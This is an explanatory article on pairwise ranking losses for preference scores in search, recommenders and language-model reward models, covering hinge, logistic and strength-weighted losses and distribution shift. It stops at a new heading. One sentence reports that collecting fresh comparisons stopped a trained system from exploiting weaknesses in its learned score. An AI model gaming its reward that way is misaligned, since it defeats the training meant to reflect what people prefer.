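# Pairwise ranking losses for preference scores, and how the scores behave under distribution shift

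## Preference scores, pairs and distribution shift

A preference score is a single number that a model assigns to an item, such as a web page, a film, or a language model's response to a prompt. A higher score means that people prefer the item more. Models usually learn these scores from pairs. A person picks one of two items, and training pushes the score of the picked item above the score of the other. It does this by minimizing a pairwise loss, which depends on the scores only through the score gap, the preferred item's score minus the other item's score. After training, the model has to score items and prompts that differ from those in its training data. Any such difference is a distribution shift, and a model that ranks its training pairs well can rank badly after one.

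### Why people compare items instead of rating them

The most direct way to collect preference scores is to ask people for a number, but two reviewers with the same opinion of an item may give it 70 and 85. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), rating scales can vary substantially between participants even after careful training, and a single participant's scale can change from one day to the next. People can choose the better of two items without using a rating scale.

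Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, compared numerical ratings with pairwise comparisons in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 100 participants either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two quantities. They then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. If people compared things by silently rating each one first, the converted ratings should have done about as well as the direct comparisons. They did worse on all seven tasks and took longer to collect. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for comparisons and 46% for ratings. The relevance of image-search results has no right answer, so the researchers measured disagreement between participants, which was 22%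 for comparisons and 27% for ratings, with median times of 105 and 185 seconds. The advantage of comparisons was smallest, 29% against 31%, for advertising taglines, which is probably the task closest to pure taste. The distance result is therefore a poor guide to how much noise comparisons remove when people judge what they like.

One drawback of comparisons is that each yields a single bit, while a rating from 0 to 100 can carry several. Shah and colleagues compared the two methods for judgements spread evenly over the items. With $n$ judgements of $d$ items, the expected squared error per item under both methods scales as $d/n$ times the variance of the noise. For comparisons, it is also multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the true values lie. More data reduces the error at the same rate for both methods, so comparisons are more accurate only when their noise is low enough.

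A comparison also leaves out how good either item is. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, gives the example of a poor method that beats a very poor one by a wide margin. The number of pairs also grows quickly, since $n$ items make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four items and 36 for nine. OpenAI took advantage of this growth when training InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers split every ranking into all its pairs. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together in training.

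### From comparisons to a score

The idea is older than machine learning. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed measuring attitudes and perceptions through paired comparisons, assuming that each judgement includes random noise that follows a bell curve. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model now in common use, although Ernst Zermelo had studied it for tournaments in the 1920s. Around 2000, researchers in the field of learning to rank applied pairwise training to search engines, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) traces its method back to that work. Modern reward models start with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained neural networks on people's choices between one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning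 Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the approach to text.

In the Bradley–Terry model every item has a score $s$, and the probability that somebody prefers item A to item B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(s(A) - s(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people pick A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other. A score gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points on the usual Elo scale.

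Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, the scores have no natural zero. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of −2 and −3. Researchers fix the zero by convention. For example, OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the responses its labellers had written averaged 0. The formula also makes an assumption about how people choose, which doesn't always hold. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. The predicted probability therefore never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in scores.

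### Pairwise accuracy and calibration

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred item gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%, and 100% is out of reach wherever people disagree. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers in their training set with 72.4% accuracy, and the project's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. It's tempting to conclude that the models had hit their ceiling, but the ceiling may sit higher. If people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others, 72.6% agreement would cap accuracy at about 73%. If every pair divided people in the same proportion, a model that always sided with the majority could reach about 84%. (This arithmetic assumes that both figures describe the same sort of pairs.)

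A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often it is right. Researchers can check this by taking all the test pairs where the model scores one item about 1 higher than the other and counting how often people preferred the higher-scored item. If the model is calibrated, people preferred that item in close to 73% of the pairs.

A model can rank pairs accurately and still assign them the wrong probabilities. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the order of any pair, so pairwise accuracy stays the same. But a score difference of 1 becomes 10, and the model now gives a probability of more than 99.99% to a preference that people share only 73% of the time. This may not matter to someone who only wants a ranked list, but it matters to someone who wants to know when to distrust the ranking.

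### Search, recommendation and reward models

A search engine scores each page against the query and ranks the pages by score. Its training pairs can come from paid judges, who say which of two pages answers the query better, or from clicks. When users skip the first result and open the third, the third was probably the better match.

A recommender scores items for a particular user, with the user's history in place of the query. Users of a streaming service rarely compare films explicitly, so the pairs come mostly from behaviour, such as a film the user watched and another they passed over on the same screen. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is wary of such indirect evidence, including page-viewing time and closed tabs, because designers may adopt it without asking how it will interact with the model's later training and deployment.

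A reward model gives preference scores to a language model's responses, and it usually learns from comparisons made by humans or machines. Engineers typically build one from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next piece of text with a small layer that outputs one number for the prompt and response together. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists what that number has to cover: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface in which the annotator worked.

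Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model on comparisons. It then adjusts the policy, the language model that writes responses, so that they score higher. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original policy. Stiennon and colleagues explain that this penalty keeps the responses similar to those in the reward model's training data.

Best-of-n selection generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It leaves the policy unchanged and requires extra computation on every prompt. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use extra computation for related techniques.

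Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains the policy on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, so the trained policy also provides a preference score. Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference.

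### Four kinds of distribution shift

New prompts are the most familiar kind of distribution shift. For example, a score trained on answers to cooking questions might be used to rate answers about tax returns. Such a shift need not hurt performance much. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model and a policy on summaries of Reddit posts, and without any training on news, the policy summarized news articles nearly as well as the human-written references. However, those references were a fairly low bar, since the labellers preferred the article's first three sentences to them.

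New items can arrive while the prompts stay the same. For example, a film recommender trained on last year's catalogue has to score this year's releases. With language models, the new items come from the policy, because every round of training changes its outputs. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected fresh comparisons throughout training, and found that this stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned score.

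The pairs can change even when the items don't, and this is easier to overlook. Suppose a wine score was trained on comparisons between supermarket wine and grand vintages, and a restaurant now uses it to choose between two vintages. Every bottle may have appeared in the training data, but the wines in each pair are now much closer in quality. People find close pairs hard too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports significant disagreement on pairs of similar outputs, even between labellers who understood the task in the same way. Closer pairs alone can greatly reduce test accuracy, even if the score is no worse. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score that matches people's preferences perfectly has an expected accuracy of 95% on pairs with a gap of 3, but 55% on pairs with a gap of 0.2.

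Researchers choose pairs in different ways. Christiano and colleagues trained several copies of their score and sent people the pairs on which the copies disagreed most. UltraFeedback, a dataset of machine judgements, pairs the highest-rated response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, according to Lambert. Accuracy on one of these sets of pairs is a poor guide to accuracy on the other.

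Finally, the preferences themselves can change. A shopper who picks a wool coat over a linen shirt in January may pick the shirt in July. Preference drift is a change over time in which of two fixed items people prefer. Lambert argues that drift can begin before training, since a person's preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, while the usual methods treat each label as independent. Switching to different people can also change the preferences. In the InstructGPT project, reward models trained on data from four-fifths of the labellers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% they achieved on labellers in their training set.

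New prompts, new items and new pairings are all forms of input shift, in which the comparisons change but people's preference between any two items, given a prompt, stays the same. A model may still order items wrongly after the shift, because it learned an approximation that held on the training data and fails elsewhere. Its old labels remain true, though, and a better model could in principle learn more from them.

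Preference drift changes the true score gap between items. Suppose the gap between the coat and the shirt goes from +1 in January to −1 in July. A score that was exactly right in January still gives the coat a 73% chance of being chosen in July, when only 27% of shoppers would take it. The January labels no longer reflect what shoppers prefer, and training on more of them would fit the model more closely to the outdated preference.

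Inputs and preferences often change together, for instance when a product launches in a new country and brings in unfamiliar prompts and people with different tastes. A drop in accuracy on new data could come from either change or both. One way to find out is to ask current users to judge pairs from the original training set. If their answers match the original labels, preferences on those pairs haven't changed, and the change in inputs is the more likely cause.

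## How hinge and logistic losses train a score

How a score behaves after any of these shifts depends on how training changed it. Training repeats one small step many times, and for a simple score we can work out that step by hand.

### One training step

Suppose people preferred item A to item B. The model scores A, then scores B with the same network and the same weights. The pairwise loss $\ell(\Delta)$ then turns the score gap, $\Delta = s(A) - s(B)$, into a penalty, which is high when B is ahead and low when A is well ahead. The training program works out how the penalty would respond to a small change in each weight $\theta$, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. By the chain rule, the gradient for one weight is

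$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \ell'(\Delta)\left(\frac{\partial s(A)}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial s(B)}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

The factor $\ell'(\Delta)$ is the slope of the loss. For the hinge and logistic losses it is never positive, because widening the gap never increases the loss. The step therefore pushes A's score up and B's score down with equal strength, determined by the size of the slope. A weight that affects both scores equally cancels in the brackets, so training on the pair doesn't change it.

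The loss pushes the scores of A and B in opposite directions, but the model computes both with the same weights, so a training step that widens the gap can still raise both scores or lower both.

### Two ways to penalise a gap

Ideally, training would minimise the number of pairs in the wrong order. But that number stays constant as the weights change until a pair flips, and then it jumps, so its slope can't guide training. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, points out that minimising this number exactly is NP-hard even when the score is just a weighted sum of features, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The hinge and logistic losses replace the count with a smoother function.

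The hinge loss is

$$\ell_{\text{hinge}}(\Delta) = \max(0,\; m - \Delta), \qquad \ell'_{\text{hinge}}(\Delta) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } \Delta < m \\ 0 & \text{if } \Delta > m \end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the target margin, the smallest gap that brings the loss to zero. (Some losses give each pair its own $m$, but the plain hinge uses one value throughout.) The logistic loss has no target margin:

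$$\ell_{\text{log}}(\Delta) = \log(1 + e^{-\Delta}), \qquad \ell'_{\text{log}}(\Delta) = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}} = -\sigma(-\Delta)$$

With $m = 1$, the two compare as follows.

| Score gap Δ | Hinge loss | Hinge slope | Logistic loss | Logistic slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | −1 | 3.049 | −0.953 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.341 | −0.289 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.287 | −0.250 |
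| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.049 | −0.047 |

The hinge loss has the same slope for a pair that is badly wrong as for a pair whose score gap is 0.1 short of the target. The slope drops to zero once the gap passes the target, and the pair then has no effect unless later steps narrow its gap again. The logistic slope shrinks gradually and never reaches zero. If the model can order all its training pairs correctly, the logistic loss keeps widening the gaps for as long as training runs.

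The logistic loss equals $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, the negative logarithm of the observed choice's probability under the Bradley–Terry model. Minimising it over a dataset therefore finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. The size of the slope is the probability of the opposite choice. At a gap of 3, the observed choice has a probability of about 95%, so the slope has a size of about 0.05. The hinge loss doesn't link gaps to probabilities, so a gap of 1 trained with it can't be read as a 73% preference.

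For badly misordered pairs, both losses grow linearly as the gap becomes more negative. This limits the effect of wrong labels. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on an obvious pair, the gradient of either loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of at most 1. With a squared penalty, the gradient would be larger for more obvious pairs.

### A worked example

This example uses a score with two features, correctness and length, so $s = w_1 \times \text{correctness} + w_2 \times \text{length}$. Both weights start at 0. The preferred response has correctness 3 and length 4, and the other has correctness 2 and length 3, so the preferred response is higher by 1 on each feature. The learning rate, which multiplies every step, is 1, and $m$ is also 1.

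With the logistic loss, the gap starts at 0, the loss at 0.693 and the slope at −0.5. The step adds 0.5 times the feature differences, giving weights of (0.5, 0.5). The new gap is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the loss falls to 0.313. The two responses now score 3.5 and 2.5, so both scores rose even though the loss pushed the rejected response's score down.

The hinge loss starts at 1, with a slope of −1. The step changes the weights to (1, 1), which raises the gap to 2 and lowers the loss to 0. The gap overshoots the target of 1 because the hinge slope stays at −1 until the gap reaches 1. A second hinge step on this pair changes nothing. A second logistic step would add another 0.27 to each weight, and a third would add 0.18.

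Both losses give length as much weight as correctness. People may have chosen the response only because it was correct, but it was also longer, so this pair can't separate the two explanations. Suppose the preferred response in the next pair is more correct by 1 and shorter by 1. The gap on this pair is 0 under either set of weights, so both losses take another full-sized step, along (1, −1). The logistic weights become (1, 0) and the hinge weights (2, 0), which leaves no weight on length. In this example, the choice of pairs matters much more than the choice of loss.

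### From graded documents to clicks

The hinge version came first. Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (1999), in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, wanted to predict grades such as "relevant", "partially relevant" and "irrelevant", which have an order but no fixed distances between them. They turned graded items into pairs. For a linear score $w \cdot x$, item A outranks item B exactly when $w \cdot (x_A - x_B) > 0$, so ranking items amounts to classifying the differences between their features. A support vector machine, then a standard classifier, could do this by minimising

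$$\|w\|^2 + C \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot (x_A - x_B)_i \ge 1 - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the amount by which pair $i$ falls short of a gap of 1, and $C$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes shortfalls. The smallest value $\xi_i$ can take is $\max(0, 1 - \Delta_i)$, so the objective is the hinge loss with $m = 1$, plus a penalty on large weights.

Without the penalty on large weights, a model that orders every pair correctly could reach any target margin just by scaling up its weights. When the penalty is included, the solution with the lowest total loss separates the pairs widely relative to the size of its weights. Herbrich and colleagues also proved that a wider separation gives a tighter bound on the expected error on new pairs, provided these come from the same distribution as the training data. The bound therefore does not apply after a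 distribution shift.

Their experiments were small. One used 107 documents that a medical search had returned for a single query, 6 to 24 of them for training. The new method misordered fewer pairs than a classifier that treated the grades as unrelated categories. In a second test, on artificial data with five grades, ordinary regression onto the grade numbers did nearly as well as the new method. The researchers attribute this to the settings they chose for the regression. The results are good evidence for using the order of the grades, but weaker evidence that training on pairs works better than regression onto the grade numbers.

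The method produced grades as well as an order, by placing a boundary halfway between the closest items of neighbouring grades. Joachims dropped the boundaries. A search engine only has to order the results for one query at a time, so he paired documents only within each query. His larger contribution was to get the pairs from clicks, without human grading.

A click is poor evidence that a page is good in absolute terms. Joachims cites data from about 1,400 queries on a university search engine that had run three ranking methods of clearly different quality. The average position of the clicked links was practically the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Users scan the first ten or so results and click on the most promising ones, however poor the list is. A click is more useful as evidence that the user preferred that link to the ones they skipped.

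His rule pairs each clicked link with every unclicked link above it. If a user clicks links 1, 3 and 7, the rule gives five pairs: 3 over 2, and 7 over 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on link 1 gives no pairs because no link is above it, and links 8 to 10 appear in no pair because the user may never have looked that far. Joachims's *Reliable Feedback from Clicking Behavior in Adaptive WWW Search* reports an eye-tracking study that supports reading clicks as relative preferences. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) extends the idea to whole sequences of searches, since people often reword a query several times before they find what they want.

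Every pair the rule produces ranks a link above one that originally appeared higher, so a model could satisfy all the pairs by reversing the original ranking. For each clicked link, Joachims added 50 more pairs that rank it above documents drawn at random from the candidates. He says these pairs stabilise the result and keep it fairly close to the original rankings.

He then tested the method on about 20 researchers and students in Dortmund, training on 260 of their queries. The system combined results from five search engines. To compare it with Google, Joachims merged the two rankings into one list, so that users saw almost equal numbers of links from each and couldn't tell which was which. Users clicked more of the learned ranking's links on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13, with no difference on the other 46. The learned score used Google's positions as inputs, which gave the method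 an advantage. A fairer comparison may be with a simple rule that lists every engine's first result, then every engine's second, and so on. The learned ranking also did better in that comparison, getting more clicks on 21 queries and fewer on 9.

### RankNet and Bayesian Personalised Ranking

*Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) introduced RankNet, which replaced the hinge loss with the logistic loss and the linear score with a neural network. RankNet uses the training step described above, which works for any model with a gradient.

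RankNet's loss also accepts uncertain labels. If $\bar{P}$ is the probability that A should rank above B, the loss is

$$\ell(\Delta) = -\bar{P}\,\Delta + \log(1 + e^{\Delta})$$

With $\bar{P} = 1$ this reduces to the logistic loss. With $\bar{P} = 0.5$ it is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training pulls the scores of tied items together. The researchers found that training on ties made little difference on artificial data. With 5,000 training items, accuracy was 69.0% without the ties and 68.8% with them.

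Their main test used 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine, with up to 1,000 documents each. People had graded only a small share of the documents, and some with the lowest grade, "poor match", were quite relevant. The researchers therefore added random ungraded documents as examples of low relevance, which brought the training set to about 3.5 million pairs. They measured quality on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list. RankNet scored 0.488 with a two-layer network and 0.477 with a linear one. The best competing method, RankProp, scored 0.460 with a linear network trained on individual documents. All three figures have a margin of error of about 0.01, so the linear comparison favours training on pairs only slightly. None of the competitors used a pairwise hinge loss, so the test doesn't show whether the logistic form helped. In practice, speed may have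 mattered as much as ranking quality. Microsoft says RankNet made as much progress in one day on one PC as its previous system had made in several days on a cluster.

Recommenders have less information to work with than search engines. A shop knows what each customer bought, but the customer may have disliked the other items or never come across them. In *BPR* (2012, first presented in 2009), Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues describe the usual practice of the time, which was to label bought items 1 and everything else 0. They point out that a model flexible enough to fit those labels perfectly would give 0 to every item the customer hadn't bought. Those are the items it has to rank, so only the penalties against overfitting make such a model usable.

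Bayesian Personalised Ranking (BPR) assumes instead that each user prefers every item they have interacted with to every item they haven't. It assumes no preference between two items in the same group. The loss is the logistic loss on the gap between the user's scores for one item from each group, plus a penalty on large weights. Both parts follow from Bayes' rule, and the penalty comes from a prior belief that the weights are small.

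The assumption produces a very large number of pairs. One of the two test datasets, from an online shop, had 426,612 purchases by 10,000 customers across 4,000 items. Nearly every purchase pairs with almost 4,000 unbought items, which makes about 1.7 billion pairs. BPR draws a user, a bought item and an unbought item at random for each step and stops long before using them all. Drawing at random also avoids many consecutive steps on the same purchase, which slowed training considerably in the researchers' tests.

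On a sample of Netflix data, a BPR model with 8 numbers per user and film matched a model with 128 trained on individual labels. The test measured how often a film the user had rated, but which was held back from training, scored higher than one they hadn't rated. This pairwise accuracy favours BPR, because the test pairs are built by the same rule as BPR's training pairs. The pairs are also easy. Rendle and colleagues calculate that a single ranking for all users, even one tuned on the test data, could reach at most 88%, and ordering films by their popularity in the test data comes within a tenth of a point of that limit. Most random pairs therefore set a popular film against an obscure one. Once the model has learned which films are popular, the logistic slope on such pairs is small, so they contribute little to learning an individual's taste.

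BPR's pairs are also less reliable evidence of preference than Joachims's. He used links the user had probably seen and passed over, while BPR treats a film as less preferred even if it never appeared on the user's screen.

### The reward-model loss

A reward model uses the same logistic loss, with the prompt in the role of the search query:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_c) - s(x, y_r)\big)$$

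Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. The loss is RankNet's with every $\bar{P}$ set to 1. The network is a full language model that takes raw text as input, whereas RankNet used 569 hand-built features. The annotator has also read both responses, so nobody has to guess which items count as rejected.

The formula had hardly changed in almost twenty years, so researchers looked for a better one. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 language model on about 80,000 preference pairs with each of eight losses. They tested each version on RewardBench, which measures pairwise accuracy in four categories. Five of the eight losses are relevant to the choice between hinge and logistic training.

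| Loss | Formula | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (plain Bradley–Terry) | log(1 + exp(−Δ)) | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Logistic with temperature | log(1 + exp(−Δ/T)) | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − Δ) | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Margin mean squared error | (Δ − m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
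| Pointwise cross-entropy | −log σ(s_c) − log(1 − σ(s_r)) | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The tie between the first two rows is expected, because dividing every gap by a constant $T$ only changes the scale of the score, and a network can rescale its own output. Margin mean squared error differs more because it also penalises gaps larger than $m$, so it pulls two scores back towards each other even when one response is far better. It had the lowest average of the pairwise losses tested, but did best among them on safety and reasoning.

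Liu and colleagues conclude that the plain logistic loss consistently outperforms the alternatives. That seems too strong, because its lead over the hinge loss is half a point, and they report only one number per loss, without error bars. The hinge loss scored slightly higher on safety and reasoning, and the logistic loss's higher average comes entirely from the two chat categories. A different $m$ might also have changed the hinge result.

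Changing the data affected scores at least as much as changing the loss. The researchers learned that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with RewardBench. When they removed the affected pairs and retrained, the average rose from 93.8 to 94.3, a gain as large as the gap between the logistic and hinge losses. The same base model trained on a different collection of 700,000 pairs scored only 88.1. From the table, I think any sensible pairwise loss will do, and working on the pairs is a better use of effort.

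### Pairwise against pointwise training

The last row of the table, pointwise cross-entropy, differs greatly from the others. This loss scores each response on its own, pushing chosen responses towards "good" and rejected ones towards "bad". It needs one scale that works across all prompts, but a rejected answer to an easy prompt may well be better than a chosen answer to a hard one. This could explain the low figure for chat, although Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

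Pointwise training is still the usual method for process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning instead of the finished response. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that it makes these models accept too many incorrect steps. In PRM800K, a widely used set of labelled solutions to maths problems, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first mistake. A model trained on such labels tends to approve any step that looks plausible. One strong model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accepted 69% of the incorrect steps in PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgement.

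The paper illustrates the difference with a correct step that scores 0.85 and a subtly wrong one that scores 0.80, so the order is already right. The pointwise loss is $-\log s$ for the correct step and $-\log(1 - s)$ for the wrong one, with slopes of −1.2 and +5. Most of the push therefore drives the wrong step towards 0, even though it shares nearly all its reasoning with the correct one. The pairwise logistic loss has slopes of −0.49 and +0.49, which push the two scores apart equally. It doesn't depend on their average, so it doesn't push both scores up or down together.

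To test this, Agrawal and colleagues trained the Qwen model further on the same set of correct and incorrect steps, once with each loss. The share of incorrect steps it accepted fell from 69.3% to 67.3% with pointwise training and to 61.8% with pairwise training. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because both losses were trained on the same data.

One weakness of this comparison is that a step counts as accepted when its score is above a fixed threshold, but scores trained on pairs have no natural zero. Lowering all the scores equally would make the model accept fewer wrong steps and reject more correct ones, without changing the pairwise loss. This may have happened to some extent. In a closely related run on 12,000 pairs, pairwise training cut the acceptance of wrong steps to 61.1%, but the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 7.1%. Comparing the two losses at the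 same rate of rejected correct steps would show how much of the gain is real. The paper offers a proof that pairwise training does better in such a comparison, but the proof assumes that pairwise training raises the scores of correct steps and lowers those of incorrect steps by a fixed amount. The researchers base this assumption on a plot of the scores.

The full method, PRISM, keeps the pairwise loss and creates more pairs by treating a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step, because even a true statement can come too early. It also trains on easy pairs before hard ones. With 132,000 pairs, PRISM accepted 47.1% of incorrect steps, compared with 67.0% for pointwise training on the enlarged data. The easy-to-hard ordering probably explains little of that difference, since it helped by only half a point in the run on 12,000 pairs. But PRISM also rejected 12.7% of correct steps,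 about twice the pointwise model's rate.

Results elsewhere were mixed. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, and its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. By the last reported stage of training, PRISM's F1 had risen from 81.8 to 82.4 on grade-school problems but had fallen on the other three sets, including from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems. The researchers also used PRISM as the reward for training a small language model. That model solved 42.5% of grade-school problems, compared with 31.2% under the original Qwen reward, and 4.0% of olympiad problems, compared with 5.0%.

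## Losses that use the strength of a preference

A plain pairwise loss uses only which item won each comparison, but many annotation forms also record how much better the winner was. An annotator might mark one answer "slightly better" because it is tidier, and another "much better" because its rival recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. If both pairs have the same score gap, the plain loss pushes the scores apart equally hard in each, and nothing in it makes the gap end up wider for the pair with the dangerous answer.

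### Subtracting a margin or multiplying the loss

Meta's researchers used the strength labels when they trained reward models for Llama 2, an open language model released in 2023. They subtracted a target margin $m$ from the score gap, with a larger $m$ for stronger preferences:

$$\ell_{\text{margin}}(\Delta) = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one version in which the target gap $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Unlike the plain hinge loss, this loss has a different target for each grade, and it still pushes the scores slightly further apart after the gap passes the target.

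Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the strength outside the logarithm:

$$\ell_{\text{scaled}}(\Delta) = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Here $m$ is a weight, so a pair with strength 3 counts as much as three copies of a pair with strength 1. The scaled loss sets no target for the gap. The names often cause confusion because some papers call this a margin loss too. For example, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "margin based".

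The table gives the value of each loss, with its slope in brackets.

| Score gap Δ | Strength m | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.049 (−0.047) | 0.127 (−0.119) | 0.049 (−0.047) |
| 3 | 3 | 0.049 (−0.047) | 0.693 (−0.500) | 0.146 (−0.142) |
| 1 | 3 | 0.313 (−0.269) | 2.127 (−0.881) | 0.940 (−0.807) |
| −3 | 1 | 3.049 (−0.953) | 4.018 (−0.982) | 3.049 (−0.953) |
| −3 | 3 | 3.049 (−0.953) | 6.002 (−0.998) | 9.146 (−2.858) |

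The margin loss mostly affects pairs that the model already orders correctly. At a gap of 3 and a strength of 3, its slope is more than ten times that of the plain loss, so training keeps widening a gap that the plain loss would barely change. Wang and colleagues worry that such high losses on correctly ordered pairs could move the model away from correct predictions. The update moves the pair's own scores in the right direction, so any harm would have to come from its effect on other pairs through the shared weights.

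The scaled loss mostly affects pairs scored in the wrong order. At a gap of −3, it is three times as steep as the plain loss. The margin loss is only 5% steeper than the plain loss there, although its value is twice as large.

Suppose the model correctly puts one response 3 points ahead, but an annotator picks the other by mistake, so the gap measured against the label is −3. If the annotator marked "slightly better", all three losses push about equally hard in the wrong direction. If the annotator marked "much better", the scaled loss pushes three times as hard. Wang and colleagues expect the scaled loss to resist errors overall, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, which carry the least weight. That is plausible, but they report no experiment testing it, and they had already filtered out many of the pairs on which annotators disagreed.

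The losses are also minimized at different gaps when annotators disagree. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A to B, 10% prefer B, and all of them mark "much better". The plain loss is minimized at a gap of log 9, about 2.2, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts back to 90%. The scaled loss is minimized at the same gap, because tripling the weight of every vote leaves the ratio between the two sides unchanged. The margin loss is minimized at a gap of about 5.1, which the formula converts to 99.4%. Scores trained with the margin loss therefore overstate how much annotators agree, unless somebody corrects for the margin afterwards. The scaled loss distorts the probabilities only when the two sides differ in strength. If the 90% had marked "slightly better" and the 10% "much better", it would be minimized at a gap of log 3, which converts to 75%.

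### Measured accuracy of the two forms

To compare the losses, Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators grade each pair from "slightly better" to "much better", with no option for a tie. Agreement on strength was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers averaged the three closest grades for each pair, then dropped pairs whose grades were far apart or averaged near zero. This raised agreement to 0.88 and left 6,766 pairs for training.

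They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with each loss and measured pairwise accuracy on RewardBench. For the last column, they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average, starting from the rating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 |
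| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss has the best average both times, but its lead is small, and both forms did worse than the plain loss on reasoning when trained from scratch. The rating model scored 93.0 before any training on pairs, so the scaled loss added 0.7 points and the other two added nothing. When the researchers removed 42 prompts, out of about 10,000, that partly matched RewardBench prompts, the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, a change similar in size to the scaled loss's gain.

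The figures are probably a little high as well, because for each run the researchers tested up to four saved versions of the model and reported the one with the best RewardBench score. RewardBench tests the model mostly on prompts and responses from outside its training data, but choosing the version by its RewardBench score weakens that test.

The same three losses also work in DPO, where the policy supplies the score, but the strength labels made no measurable difference there. On Arena Hard, where a language model judges responses to difficult user requests, the three policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

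### Asking which preference is stronger

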